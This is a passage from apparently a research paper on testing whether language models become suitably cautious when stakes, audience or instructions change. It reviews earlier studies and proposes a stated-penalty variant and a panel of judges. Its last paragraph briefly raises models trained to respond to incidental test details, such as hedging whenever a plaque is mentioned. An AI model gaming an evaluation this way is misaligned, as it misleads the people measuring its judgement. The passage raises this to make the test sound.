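Several studies have tested parts of this, but none of these studies varied stakes, audience and instructions separately while recording all five kinds of reply. Kalai, Wu and Wang, each with colleagues, held the questions fixed and varied a stated penalty, but mainly recorded whether the model answered or abstained. Moon kept the threshold the same and varied an instruction about the form of the reply. Luo and colleagues came closest to testing implied stakes by pairing the same false claim with a low-stakes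 task (personal notes) and a high-stakes one (an official leaflet). This changed the audience as well as the stakes, so their results can't separate the two. Bila and colleagues recorded clarifying questions and varied the speaker, but kept the consequences of an error the same.

Adding a version of each question that states the penalty outright would be useful. If a model becomes suitably cautious when the prompt states a penalty of 9 but not when the user mentions a plaque, it has failed to infer the stakes. If it ignores both, the problem is in how it estimates its own confidence or how it acts on that estimate, and training it to recognize serious situations won't help.

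The hardest step is deciding which replies are suitable. People will disagree about whether a neighbour wants "probably 1851" or just "1851", and a panel drawn from one country or profession may mistake its own conventions for good judgement. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the panel's choices and how far its members agreed on each version. They should also keep some versions secret, or developers will train their models to respond to incidental details of the test, for example by hedging whenever someone mentions a plaque.
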